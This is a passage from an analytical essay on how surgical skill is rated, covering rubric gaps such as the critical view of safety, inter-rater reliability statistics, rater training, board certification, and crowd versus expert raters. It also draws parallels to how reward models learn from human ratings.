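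Raters also find tissue handling hard to score. *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* reports the reliability of each OSATS item as an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances. Reliability was 0.83 for the total score but only 0.50 for respect for tissue, the lowest of the seven items.

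### The critical view of safety

A rubric can also leave something out altogether. The clearest surgical example concerns a safety step in keyhole gallbladder removal, the operation whose rapid spread led to many bile duct injuries.

The gallbladder drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and a small artery. The main bile duct runs close by and can be mistaken for the cystic duct, so before cutting anything, the surgeon should clear away the fat and scar tissue around the cystic duct and artery, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Together, these three steps establish the critical view of safety.

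Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, tested whether surgeons with good technique also achieve this view. They took 160 videos of gallbladder removals from public websites and cut each to 60 seconds or less, ending when the surgeon clipped or cut a structure. Crowd workers watched a tutorial on the critical view, then scored every clip for technique on GOALS and for the view on a separate scale. The researchers sorted the clips into four groups by GOALS score and drew ten at random from each. Five expert surgeons then scored these 40 clips on both scales.

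A clip counted as a top technical performance if it averaged at least 15 on GOALS, and its critical view was satisfactory if it averaged at least 5. Both the crowd and the experts put 16 clips in the top technical group. The critical view in those clips averaged 3.8 from the crowd and 3.6 from the experts, well short of satisfactory.

The published abstract reports that 12.5% of the 16 clips in the top technical group were satisfactory, which would be two clips. That figure is probably a mistake. A conference abstract on the same data, *Technical performance does not correlate with completion of the critical view*, reports that experts rated 31% of the 16 satisfactory, which is five clips, and that the crowd rated none satisfactory. Another, *Concordance between crowd workers and faculty experts in assessment*, reports that experts rated 12.5% of the videos overall satisfactory, and 12.5%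 of 40 is also five. The simplest explanation is that five of the 40 clips passed, all of them in the top technical group, and that the 12.5% in the published abstract is the rate for all 40 clips rather than for the 16. If so, 11 of the 16 best technical performances lacked a satisfactory view, rather than 14.

The conference title is misleading too, because clips with better technique generally showed more parts of the critical view. The correlation was 0.71 for the experts' ratings and 0.77 for the crowd's. If the reading above is right, no clip outside the top group showed the view satisfactorily. Good technique may make the view easier to achieve, but most of the top performances still fell short. A halo effect could also have inflated the correlation, since the same raters scored both technique and the view.

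Correlation can't by itself establish that a high rubric score means safe surgery. A coefficient of 0.71 would normally count as good evidence that GOALS scores reflect safety, but it describes how the clips rank against each other, and a clip can rank near the top on both scales without showing that it was safe to cut.

### Sixty seconds from a public website

A short video excerpt may not show everything the surgeon did. The surgeon might have checked the view from both sides two minutes earlier, or the uploader might have cut that part out. The researchers reduced this problem by ending each excerpt when the surgeon first clipped or cut something, when the view should already be in place, and by giving credit for anything visible from either the front or the back. They couldn't eliminate it, because a surgeon who had checked the back earlier might not have shown it again.

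Public videos are also an unusual sample. Some surgeons upload their best work, and others upload difficult cases because they are interesting, so the bias could go either way. Even without bias, 16 clips would give only a rough estimate. So we can't infer from the study how often skilled surgeons in general skip the step, or that any of these surgeons put a patient at risk.

The ratings still support the narrower conclusion that a clip could get a high GOALS score without showing a satisfactory critical view. Raters judged both from the same minute of video, so anything the clip left out was missing from both judgments. Anyone who received only the GOALS score would not have known that the clip didn't show a satisfactory view.

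### A missing criterion and a badly scored one

When raters score a criterion badly, as they seem to do with "respect for tissue", the usual remedies are to write clearer descriptions of each level, have the raters practice together, or average scores from more raters. None of these helps if the criterion isn't on the form. Fifty raters could agree perfectly on all five GOALS items without recording whether the surgeon had identified the bile duct.

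GOALS is meant to work for any keyhole operation, and most of them don't involve the gallbladder, so it has no item for the critical view. The critical view was not especially hard to score. The five experts' intraclass correlation for it was 0.72, according to Deal and colleagues, compared with 0.50 for respect for tissue in the OSATS study. It wasn't tacit knowledge, since surgeons could already describe it and Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a multimedia tutorial*, set out to teach people how to assess it. A general rubric tends to miss whatever matters only in particular cases, even when the people who wrote it understand those cases well.

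The remedy is to add the criterion, and surgeons have done so. Chowbey, Morales-Conde and colleagues built the critical view into a six-item tool for gallbladder removal, and Adrales, Ardito and colleagues (2023), in *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy critical view of safety (LC-CVS)*, had 12 expert surgeons apply it to 35 videos. But this approach requires a separate tool for every operation, and each tool needs its own validation. Even then, Nikolian and colleagues found in the hernia study that raters generally agreed less on hard cases, where judgment is most needed, than on easy ones.

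Adding an item for the critical view isn't enough if the scores are summed. If GOALS had the view as a sixth item, also scored from 1 to 5, a surgeon with perfect technique who never establishes the view would get 26 out of 30. A surgeon who earns a 4 on everything, including the view, would get 24. The first surgeon would still score higher, even though that operation is more likely to injure the patient. To prevent this, the rubric has to fail any operation without the view, whatever its other scores. A reward that is a weighted sum of criteria has the same weakness unless the weight on the safety criterion is large enough to outweigh everything else.

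A rubric's scores can't show what it leaves out, because a dangerous operation and a safe one may get the same marks. Deal and colleagues found what the rubric was missing by judging its highest-scoring performances against a standard it didn't contain. A developer can do the same by showing experts the highest-reward answers, without the rubric, and asking what is wrong with them.

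## How far expert raters agree

A rubric gives a usable score only if the surgeons who apply it give similar scores to the same operation. Researchers have measured this agreement hundreds of times, but they use several statistics, and some of these can be high even when two raters disagree about every performance.

### Association and agreement

Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if the raters never agree, because correlation measures association (whether the scores rise and fall together), while agreement means giving the same score. Suppose two surgeons score the same four recordings from 1 to 5. One gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but every recording gets two different scores. With a pass mark of 3, the first surgeon would pass two recordings and the second would pass three.

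Real raters show the same pattern. Sirajudeen and colleagues found that two raters' OSATS scores for ten practice videos had a correlation of 0.954 but differed by an average of 2.1 points. In *Educational value of surgical videos on YouTube*, three trainees graded 25 teaching videos as good, moderate or poor. Cronbach's alpha, another measure of association, was a respectable 0.73, but all three trainees agreed on only eight videos.

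Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as pass and fail, after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 surgeons and agree on 86. Judges who passed surgeons at random at that rate would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Kappa is low because nearly everyone passes, so the judges would agree on most surgeons by chance.

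For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in scores into differences between performances (P), differences between the raters' average scores (R), and leftover error (E):

ICC = P / (P + R + E)

Some versions of the ICC leave out R and so measure association. Leaving it out makes a large difference for the two surgeons above.

| Measure | Result for the four recordings |
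|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC without R | 1.00 |
| ICC with R | 0.77 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |

The ICC also depends on who is in the sample. If a study mixes medical students with experts, P is large, and the same raters get a higher ICC than they would with surgeons of similar skill.

Whether association between raters is good enough for a reward depends on which rater scores which answers. Training typically compares answers to the same question, so a rater's strictness cancels out if that rater scores all of them. If a strict rater scores some and a lenient rater scores the rest, an answer can score higher just because the lenient rater read it. Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this problem, since even a lenient rater has to pick one.

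### What the surgical studies report

Groenier, Brummer and colleagues, in *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*, reviewed studies published up to the end of 2016 and found 491 estimates of inter-rater reliability in 247 documents. They held that a tool used for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a surgeon may practice, should have a reliability of at least 0.90 on a statistic that measures agreement. Only 14% of the estimates met both conditions, even when the reviewers counted every intraclass correlation coefficient as a measure of agreement.

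About half of the 420 estimates examined more closely used measures of association. Most documents also left out information needed to judge the result: 78% gave no clear indication of statistical uncertainty, and 64% didn't make clear whether the raters had any training. Only 14 documents included enough information for their results to be pooled.

| | Pooled kappa | Pooled proportion of agreement |
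|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Rating scales | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Pass or fail decisions | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.84 |

No kappa or proportion-of-agreement estimate for a rating scale reached 0.90. Pass or fail decisions had the lowest kappa and the highest raw agreement (1.00), which can happen when most candidates pass. But the two figures come from different studies, and each rests on only two estimates. The confidence interval for the raw agreement runs up to 1.2, which is impossible for a proportion and shows how limited the data are. The overall kappa of 0.78 is respectable, but it comes from the small minority of studies that reported their results fully, and nobody knows whether the others would match it.

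Published inter-rater reliabilities for OSATS range from 0.64 to 0.72. These are below both the 0.90 that some researchers require for high-stakes tests and the 0.80 that others accept.

Experts seem to agree better when the task is small. In *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, four surgeons watched videos averaging about 15 seconds and rated how well other surgeons placed clips during gallbladder removals. The ICC for a single rater was 0.79. Raters of a whole operation have to decide which moments count, but videos this short show every rater the same few movements. That would explain the higher agreement, although the study didn't test it by having the same surgeons rate complete operations.

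### Training the raters

If raters disagree because they read the form differently, training should help. Maniar's study tested this in a randomized trial with 47 surgeons, who scored trainees' stitches. Just before scoring, 24 watched a seven-minute video of frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a common standard by defining the terms on the form and describing the performance that deserves each score. The video defined "unnecessary force", for example, as gripping the edges of the skin too roughly or jamming the needle through without following its curve. The other 23 went straight to scoring. Everyone rated the same ten videos, which showed only the trainees' gloved hands.

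| ICC | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on a 10 cm line | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| OSATS-style global scale | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Checklist | 0.46 | 0.33 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and training didn't significantly improve validity either. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each surgeon gave ten ratings, and a firm test would have needed about 60. With training, reliability was higher on all three tools, but the same surgeons used all three, so this is weaker evidence than three independent improvements would be.

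Evidence from other fields favors training. A meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, mainly of research on judging employees, compared four kinds of rater training and found frame-of-reference training most effective. Two trials with surgeons before Maniar's also found no significant benefit, but both were probably also too small to detect one. Surgeons may also be harder to train than other raters, because they already have firm standards of their own. Training probably helps somewhat, but nobody has shown how much it helps surgeons.

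Some teams train raters for much longer. In *Objective assessment of intraoperative skills for robot-assisted partial nephrectomy (RAPN)*, two surgeons spent eight hours in meetings with a training expert, then practiced until they agreed on at least 80% of their judgments. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* describes the same method for bowel surgery. The 80% is raw agreement, which is not corrected for chance. If surgeons perform 90% of the items correctly, raters who mark 90% of items as correct at random would agree on 82% of them. Raters who practice until they agree will also reach the target whether or not they have settled on the right standard.

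*Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* (Akagi, Endo and colleagues, 2020) reports that agreement between the two judges in Japan's national video examination for keyhole surgeons was only 0.31 in the first year. Agreement improved after the organizers revised the criteria and held consensus meetings, but there was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the meetings contributed.

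### Surgeons rating themselves

Surgeons are readily available to rate their own videos, but their ratings can differ sharply from their peers'. In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020), 25 surgeons each submitted a video of a typical stomach-reduction operation. The surgeons and their peers scored the videos on a scale from 1 (a surgeon in training) to 5 (a master surgeon). Self-ratings ranged from 2.5 to 5.

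The researchers divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peers' rating. The six surgeons with the highest ratios received a mean peer rating of 2.98 and rated themselves 58% higher on average, or roughly 4.7. The six with the lowest ratios received a mean peer rating of 3.79 and rated themselves 6% lower, or roughly 3.6.

Some of this pattern comes from how the ratio is calculated. It divides the self-rating by the peer rating, so surgeons with low peer ratings would tend to have high ratios even if all self-ratings were random. The study has better evidence that poor surgeons don't see their own faults: surgeons who overrated themselves also had more leaks after a different, more complex operation, and leaks aren't part of the ratio. This finding is tentative because each group had six surgeons. Still, the gaps between self-ratings and peer ratings are wide enough that a surgeon's opinion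 of their own work shouldn't be treated as another expert score.

### How many raters it takes

Averaging several independent raters is a more dependable way to raise reliability than training them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the same calculation that links Cronbach's alpha to the correlation between items, with raters in place of items. It works because averaging k raters' scores doesn't change the real differences between performances but divides the variance of the random error by k. Suppose r is 0.38, as in a study of robotic kidney surgery. Real differences make up 0.38 of the variance in one rater's scores, and error makes up 0.62. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the error to about 0.207, so reliability is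 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.207), or about 0.65.

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 15 |
| 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 3 |

Surgical programs rarely use that many. In the international study *Development of a robotic training curriculum for visceral and gastrointestinal surgical trainees*, experts voted to recommend at least two expert raters. One would be the trainee's own supervisor, and another expert might join if the two disagreed significantly. Given the published reliabilities for OSATS, the average of two raters' scores would have a reliability of only 0.78 to 0.84. In *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions*, researchers used videos to vet surgeons for a trial of esophageal surgery, and a single assessor reviewed 32 of the 62 videos.

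A published ICC can describe the reliability of one rater or of the average of several, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, 20 surgeons rated the output of an AI tool that labels blood vessels. The ICC was 0.806 for one surgeon and 0.988 for the average of all 20. The average of 20 raters would reach 0.92 even if each rater's reliability were only 0.38. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* reports an ICC of 0.632 between surgeons and residents who scored 283 gallbladder removals, but this is for the average of two raters and implies about 0.46 for one.

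The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently. As with halo error, averaging can't remove an error they all share. Suppose surgeons generally give too much credit for speed. Of the 0.38 that looked like real differences between performances, perhaps 0.28 reflects skill and 0.10 reflects this bias. As more raters are added, the random error would disappear and reliability would approach 1, but about a quarter of the variation in the average score (0.10 out of 0.38) would still come from the bias. An inter-rater study can't detect this, because raters with the same bias agree.

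### Use in certification

Reliability matters most when a score decides whether someone may practice. By 2026, the American Board of Surgery, which certifies general surgeons in the United States, had considered video-based assessment for several years but had not required it.

In 2021 the American Board of Surgery announced a pilot in which surgeons would upload recordings of their own operations and review those of their peers. Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues, in *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment*, write that the board had never rigorously assessed surgeons' technique and had relied on training program directors to vouch for it. The organizers assigned 546 surgeons to three commercial platforms, and 274 actively participated. In a survey afterwards, 77% of respondents said video should be part of continuous certification, the process by which practicing surgeons keep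 their certificates. These were volunteers who received educational credit, so surgeons in general may be less keen. Pryor and colleagues recommended continuing with low-stakes feedback, and said that rater training and reliability would need assessment if the stakes rose.

The American Board of Surgery's *Continuous Certification Program Summary*, which gives dates for 2026, lists a medical license, educational credits, participation in a quality program and a written assessment among the requirements, but no video of an operation. For new surgeons, the board's *ABS Welcomes Drs. Chassin and Stewart as Chair and Vice Chair* (2026) still describes certification as at least five years of training followed by written and oral exams.

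The board has also begun collecting a different kind of rating. The American Board of Surgery's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* explains that supervisors watch trainees at work and make frequent, quick judgments about how much independence they can handle. According to the board's *Board Update* (2025), supervisors had completed more than 525,000 of these assessments in general surgery by October 2025, and every candidate for the 2028 qualifying examination must submit a set. The supervisors know whom they are rating, so they may share a bias toward a trainee with a good reputation. But many rough ratings can average out random error better than two careful ones.

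The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) still wants video to become a requirement for board certification. The September 2025 agenda of its *Video Based Assessment Task Force* (2025) lists this as a goal, but the business plan for achieving it is on hold. In March, the task force estimated that the program would need 1,000 to 1,500 paying applicants to support itself. In its first pilot, SAGES waived an application fee for newly trained specialists who submitted two videos, and 16 completed the process.

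Since 2004, surgeons in Japan have been able to submit an unedited recording of a whole operation, which two judges score without knowing whose it is. Akagi and colleagues report that 537 of 1,114 applicants passed over four years. Early studies of this examination found kappas of only 0.22 to 0.59 between the judges.

Agreement seems to have been much higher in a related Japanese examination, for treating high pressure in the veins around the liver. Ohta, Murashima and colleagues (2021), in *The skill qualification system for portal hypertension in Japan*, report that the two judges agreed on whether to pass 68 of 79 applicants, or 86%. Because kappa can be misleading when nearly everyone passes, they used AC1, a similar statistic that corrects for chance differently. AC1 was 0.84, which they describe as almost perfect agreement.

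But an AC1 of 0.84 with 11 split decisions is possible only if there was at most one applicant whom both judges failed. When one judge thought an applicant should fail, the other almost always disagreed. Kappa would be between −0.07 and 0.13, which is close to chance. The ICC for the numerical scores was also low, at 0.19. Low figures are partly to be expected because the applicants were all experienced specialists who differed little. Even so, the purpose of a pass-or-fail examination is to identify the people who shouldn't pass, and the judges almost never agreed on who they were. A committee settled the split cases, and five applicants failed in the end.

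### Error or a different view

Everything so far has treated disagreement as a fault in the measurement. Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the 'black box' differently*, distinguish three views of why assessors differ, which can all be partly true:

- Assessors apply the criteria incorrectly, and training can correct them.
- Human judgment has built-in limits, such as a reliance on stereotypes and on comparisons with the last person seen, and training can't fully remove them.
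- Assessors notice different things and interpret them differently, and more than one of their views may be valid.

Suppose a trainee works slowly near the bile duct. One surgeon scores her 2 because she wastes time, and another scores her 4 because she is careful where an injury would be disastrous. If one surgeon has misread the form, their average of 3 is probably closer to the truth than either score. If both have noticed something real, the average describes her as middling, which neither surgeon judged her to be. Lee, Brain and Martin (2019), in *From opening the 'black box' to looking behind the curtain*, add that the setting also shapes an assessor's judgment, so two ratings may differ because the raters worked under different conditions.

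Having experts score the same recordings twice is one way to separate random error from differences of opinion. An expert with a distinctive but stable view will agree with their own earlier scores and disagree with other people's. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, two experienced surgeons scored 45 recordings of simulated prostate operations. Reliability was 0.61 between the surgeons and 0.68 when they rated the same performance again.

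If the two figures are comparable, about 0.32 of the variation came from inconsistency in each surgeon's own ratings, and only about 0.07 came from lasting differences between the two surgeons. That supports averaging their ratings, but two surgeons are far too few to settle the matter, and they may have had similar training and opinions. A lasting difference also may not reflect a valid judgment, because a rater can be consistently wrong. Asking the raters for their reasons would help show whether it does.

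For someone specifying a reward, random error is the least serious of these problems. A surgeon's certificate may depend on one or two recordings, so each recording needs several raters. A reward model is trained on thousands of rated answers, however, and random errors in the ratings tend to cancel out during training. It can therefore learn a fairly accurate standard even if only one expert judges each answer.

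Averaging experts' ratings doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every expert scores a point too low, this does little harm because the order of the answers stays the same. But if they all favor confident wording, confidently worded answers get higher average scores, and each round of training makes such answers more likely. Adding experts with the same bias reduces the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the bias.

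When experts hold different but valid views, averaging their scores can produce a standard that none of them holds. Suppose half the experts score a short answer 5 and a detailed one 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both answers average 3. A compromise that everyone scores 3.5 then gets the highest reward, though no expert thinks it is the best answer.

Choices between pairs of answers have a similar problem. If labelers prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the usual formula for a reward model scores A about 0.4 points higher. The gap is the same whether every labeler found the choice difficult or 60% were sure of A and 40% were sure of B. In the second case the labelers hold two different standards, and the model learns to favor the majority's.

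An expert who disagrees with the other raters may have noticed a danger they missed. If four experts score an answer 4 and the fifth scores it 1 because it recommends a harmful dose, the average is 3.4, which is higher than that of a safe answer all five scored 3. A developer who keeps the individual scores can find the 1 and ask the expert about it before training on the average.

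## What lay raters see and miss

Averaging removes random error only if there are enough raters, and few hospitals can spare ten surgeons to watch one recording. Crowd workers are much easier to find. For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether the average score of a few dozen crowd workers can replace that of a small panel of experts.

### Fast, fairly cheap and often in agreement

Crowds are faster than experts. In *C-SATS*, a study of 25 applicants to a urology training program, crowd workers returned 3,938 assessments in under three and a half hours, while 150 expert assessments took an average of 22 days to arrive. In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills for Validation of Basic Laparoscopic Urologic Skills* (Kowalewski, Comstock and colleagues, 2016), the crowd was about 60 times faster than a panel of five surgeons.

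The saving in money is smaller. *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein* (Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that having three surgeons review a ten-minute video costs $75 to $126, while a crowd worker gets $0.50 to $1.00. But researchers typically use 30 to 50 workers per video, so the crowd's total pay is $15 to $50.

*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a systematic review of 32 studies, found generally moderate to very strong correlations between crowd and expert ratings, with Pearson coefficients from 0.7 to 0.95. The correlation was questionable or not significant in six of the studies. The reviewers concluded that crowds can give accurate feedback on both simulated and live surgery.

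### Twelve bladder repairs

*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) is one of the most successful studies. Twelve surgeons, from novice trainees to faculty, used a robot to sew up the bladder of a live pig. Two groups then scored the anonymized recordings on the five GEARS items that a viewer can judge, for a total between 5 and 25. Seven experienced robotic surgeons rated all twelve videos without pay, and fifty crowd workers rated each video for $0.75 apiece.

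The crowd workers had to pick the better of two surgeons shown side by side doing a simple exercise, and later answer a question that checked whether they were paying attention. The researchers paid everyone but discarded the scores of workers who failed either check, which left 487 of 600. All the crowd's scores arrived within five hours. The surgeons took 14 days, although each had less than an hour of footage to watch, so most of the delay must have come from their schedules.

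The correlation between the lay raters' and the experts' average scores was 0.95. Both groups gave the top score to the same surgeon and put the same five surgeons at the bottom. Holst and colleagues acknowledge that the range of skill was wide enough for lay people to see the differences easily. Among the eight surgeons whom the experts scored highest, the correlation drops to about 0.80. Three of the researchers later held shares in C-SATS, a company set up to sell crowd ratings, though they had collected the data before the company existed.

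### Ranking and calibration

A correlation of 0.95 means that the crowd ranked the surgeons almost as the experts did, but not that it was well calibrated, with scores close to the experts' own. The crowd's average was higher than the experts' for all twelve videos, and the gap was largest for the surgeon whom the experts thought weakest.

| | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon whom the experts scored highest | 18.71 | 21.49 |
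| Mean of all twelve | 15.43 | 19.09 |
| Surgeon whom the experts scored lowest | 9.00 | 15.48 |
| Surgeons below 15 | 4 | 0 |

If the pass mark were 15, or an average of 3 per item, the experts would fail four surgeons and the crowd would pass everyone.

When a crowd ranks surgeons well, its poor calibration is fairly easy to fix. For these twelve videos, multiplying the crowd's score by 1.4 and subtracting 11.3 gives 18.8 for the best surgeon and 10.4 for the weakest, which is much closer to the experts' scores. A training program could have experts score a sample of videos, work out a similar correction, and apply it to the crowd's scores for the rest. The correction would probably work less well on new videos than on those used to calculate it.

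In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery* (Paley, Grove and colleagues, 2021), five experts and more than 300 crowd workers scored 50 recordings by surgeons ranging from first-year residents to attending physicians (fully qualified surgeons). Crowd and expert scores had a correlation of 0.865, but the crowd gave residents higher scores than the experts did, and the overestimate was largest for novices. To correct for this, the researchers developed a formula that predicted the experts' score from the crowd's score and the length of the video. It accounted for 92% of the variation in expert scores in the original recordings and 80% in a separate set of 28.

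The opposite failure, in which the crowd matches the experts' average but not their ranking, is harder to repair, because no formula based on the crowd's scores alone can recover the experts' order. In the esophagus study, Ketel and colleagues found that the crowd and the experts gave the clips the same mean score, 14.34 out of 20. But the two groups ranked the clips very differently, and the ICC between them was only 0.18. The experts' scores ran from 7.5 to 19.5, while the crowd's all fell between 12.8 and 15.6. Some of this difference is expected, because an average of 30 people's scores varies less than an average of two. But averaging doesn't explain why the crowd gave middling scores to clips the experts thought very good or very bad.

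### How a crowd can match experts who disagree

In the study by Powers and colleagues, five surgeons submitted 14 clips of a delicate stage in robotic kidney surgery, when the surgeon frees the kidney's artery and vein. Five experts went through a training module, and two failed its final test because they scored a video more than three points away from the reference score. Even the three who passed agreed poorly, with an ICC of 0.38, yet the crowd's scores correlated with theirs at 0.82.

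The crowd seems to have matched the experts' average better than the experts matched each other. This is possible because averaging cancels out some of the experts' individual errors. As calculated earlier, averaging three such experts' ratings raises reliability from 0.38 to about 0.65.

Because the experts' average still contains error, even a perfect measure of what the three experts had in common would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.80, the square root of 0.65. The correlation of 0.82 is therefore about as high as could be expected, but it is a rough estimate. With 14 clips, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.94, and the uncertainty is greater still because the clips came from only five surgeons.

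Deal, Lendvay and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, found much the same with 21 clips of interns doing keyhole surgery exercises. The six experts' agreement with one another was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, and their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the crowd's.

Expert scores can't serve as a standard for judging a crowd when the experts don't agree at all. For *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed*, Conti, Brubaker and colleagues (2018) collected 30 recordings of residents breaking up kidney stones with a laser, filmed through the thin scope they were steering. The ICC between five experts was below 0.001 for the overall score. The crowd's scores correlated with the experts' only on stone retrieval, but the expert scores were so unreliable that the mismatch reveals little about the crowd.

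The crowd also tended to give lower scores to residents with more training (a correlation of −0.44), a result that doesn't depend on the experts' scores. Senior residents may have moved the scope faster, which can look erratic from inside the kidney, or supervisors may have helped junior residents more. Conti and colleagues concluded that video from the scope isn't a reliable basis for assessing trainees in this operation. Adding more crowd or expert raters wouldn't have solved that problem.

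### Surgeons of similar skill

Crowds do best when the performances differ widely. In *C-SATS*, no applicant rated in the top five by either the crowd or the experts was rated in the bottom five by the other group. But the crowd's full ranking poorly matched the faculty's final list of preferred applicants, with an agreement of 0.46. The faculty presumably considered more than dexterity. The crowd's agreement with the experts also varied by task, from 0.92 for moving pegs with keyhole instruments to 0.62 for tying knots by hand.

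Hospitals usually need to compare people who can all operate. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) submitted 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs by 48 surgeons to the commercial C-SATS platform. For gallbladder removals, residents and fellows averaged 20.21 out of 25 and practicing surgeons averaged 20.25. For hernia repairs, the averages were 20.45 and 20.46. The company reported that its raters' reliability was above 0.9 but could not disclose the data.

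These scores carried some information, since practicing surgeons who had done more of the operations tended to score higher. The real differences between the recordings may also have been small. Surgeons submitted videos they considered representative, the cases were routine, and residents and practicing surgeons took about the same time to operate. Still, a program could hardly use scores this close together to decide who was ready to operate alone.

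*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, which shares three authors with the favorable 2022 review, later gave lay raters a harder test, and they did much worse. 149 volunteers from a Danish panel of patients each watched ten clips of simulated prostate operations. A third of the surgeons were residents who had never performed a robotic operation, a third were experienced with the robot but new to this procedure, and a third did the procedure regularly. The volunteers' GEARS ratings separated the residents from the most experienced surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation.

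The researchers also asked the volunteers whether they would trust the doctor in each clip to perform robotic surgery on them, a question that needed no rubric. The volunteers said yes for 49% of the clips of residents and 52% of those of each experienced group.

The two expert raters could tell the residents from the most experienced surgeons, but the comparison with the volunteers favored the experts. The researchers added up the experts' scores across all three parts of the operation but analyzed the volunteers' scores one part at a time, because individual volunteers were too inconsistent. This difference in analysis can't explain the volunteers' answers about trust, which pooled nearly 1,500 judgments. The 25 volunteers with some health care training, such as nurses, gave scores slightly further from the experts' than the other volunteers did. In the cataract study, however, students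 who had edited the videos gave scores closer to the experts' than the crowd did. Familiarity with the particular operation may matter more than general medical knowledge, though these students may have differed from the crowd in other ways.

A crowd's opinion of similar surgeons also depends heavily on which minutes it sees. For *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) took 56 videos of real robotic operations, half from the top fifth of crowd scores and half from the bottom fifth. A new crowd watched only the first minute of each. When the researchers split the new scores at the median, 22 surgeons changed groups. If the first minute had carried no information about the longer video, about 28 would have changed. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a surgeon's skill may fluctuate from minute to minute, but the scores of such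 similar surgeons may also have been mostly noise.

### Dexterity and the whole operation

Raters can watch how someone handles a needle without knowing what the operation requires, but judging whether the operation went well takes more knowledge. *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance* (Deal, Scully and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of judgment in 32 operations by residents. Crowd workers and the attending surgeons scored technique on GOALS for keyhole operations or OSATS for open ones. They also rated overall performance and, on the Zwisch scale, how much guidance the resident needed. The table shows how the ratings correlated within each group.

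| | Attending surgeons | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| GOALS and overall performance | 0.93 | −0.06 |
| OSATS and overall performance | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| GOALS and guidance needed | 0.77 | −0.40 |
| OSATS and guidance needed | 0.65 | 0.11 |

Attending surgeons tended to rate overall performance highly when they rated technique highly, but the crowd's ratings of the two were almost unrelated. The crowd's figures are imprecise, and one must contain a misprint, because the published confidence interval for the estimate of 0.22, −0.46 to 0.20, does not include it.

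The comparison is also unfair to the crowd. The attending surgeons had just operated with the resident, so they knew whose work they were scoring and how much help they had given. The crowd saw only a shortened video. A halo effect could have raised the attending surgeons' correlations, since each filled in all the forms for a resident. So the study doesn't establish that surgeons would judge the whole operation better than the crowd from the same video.

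Ketel and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison because their experts and crowd workers watched the same clips. The experts also scored each full operation with a detailed tool designed for removing the esophagus. Total scores on this tool correlated at 0.76 with the experts' GOALS scores and at 0.19 with the crowd's. The same two experts applied both tools to each operation, which probably inflated the 0.76. But the experts' GOALS scores also correlated at −0.81 with blood loss, which nobody rated, compared with −0.39 for the crowd's. With only eight operations, the difference between the experts and the crowd is suggestive at best.

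Crowds have particular trouble judging how gently a surgeon treats tissue. In the kidney study, crowd and expert scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 for the other GEARS items but only 0.35 for force sensitivity. In the esophagus study, tissue handling had the lowest agreement of the four GOALS items, at −0.08. A viewer has to infer force from how the tissue stretches and know how much that tissue can bear. Experts find this hard too, since respect for tissue was the least reliable OSATS item in the study described earlier, so the low agreement may be partly due to the experts' ratings.

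Crowd scores of real surgery can be informative. UroToday (2017) reports a study in which 285 crowd workers rated 29 surgeons on one step of prostate removal, joining the bladder to the urethra. Patients of surgeons in the top quarter had fewer catheter replacements and readmissions than those of the bottom quarter, though heavy bleeding was no less common. A lay person can see a good deal in surgical sewing, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters was fairly wide.

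### Are raters just rewarding speed?

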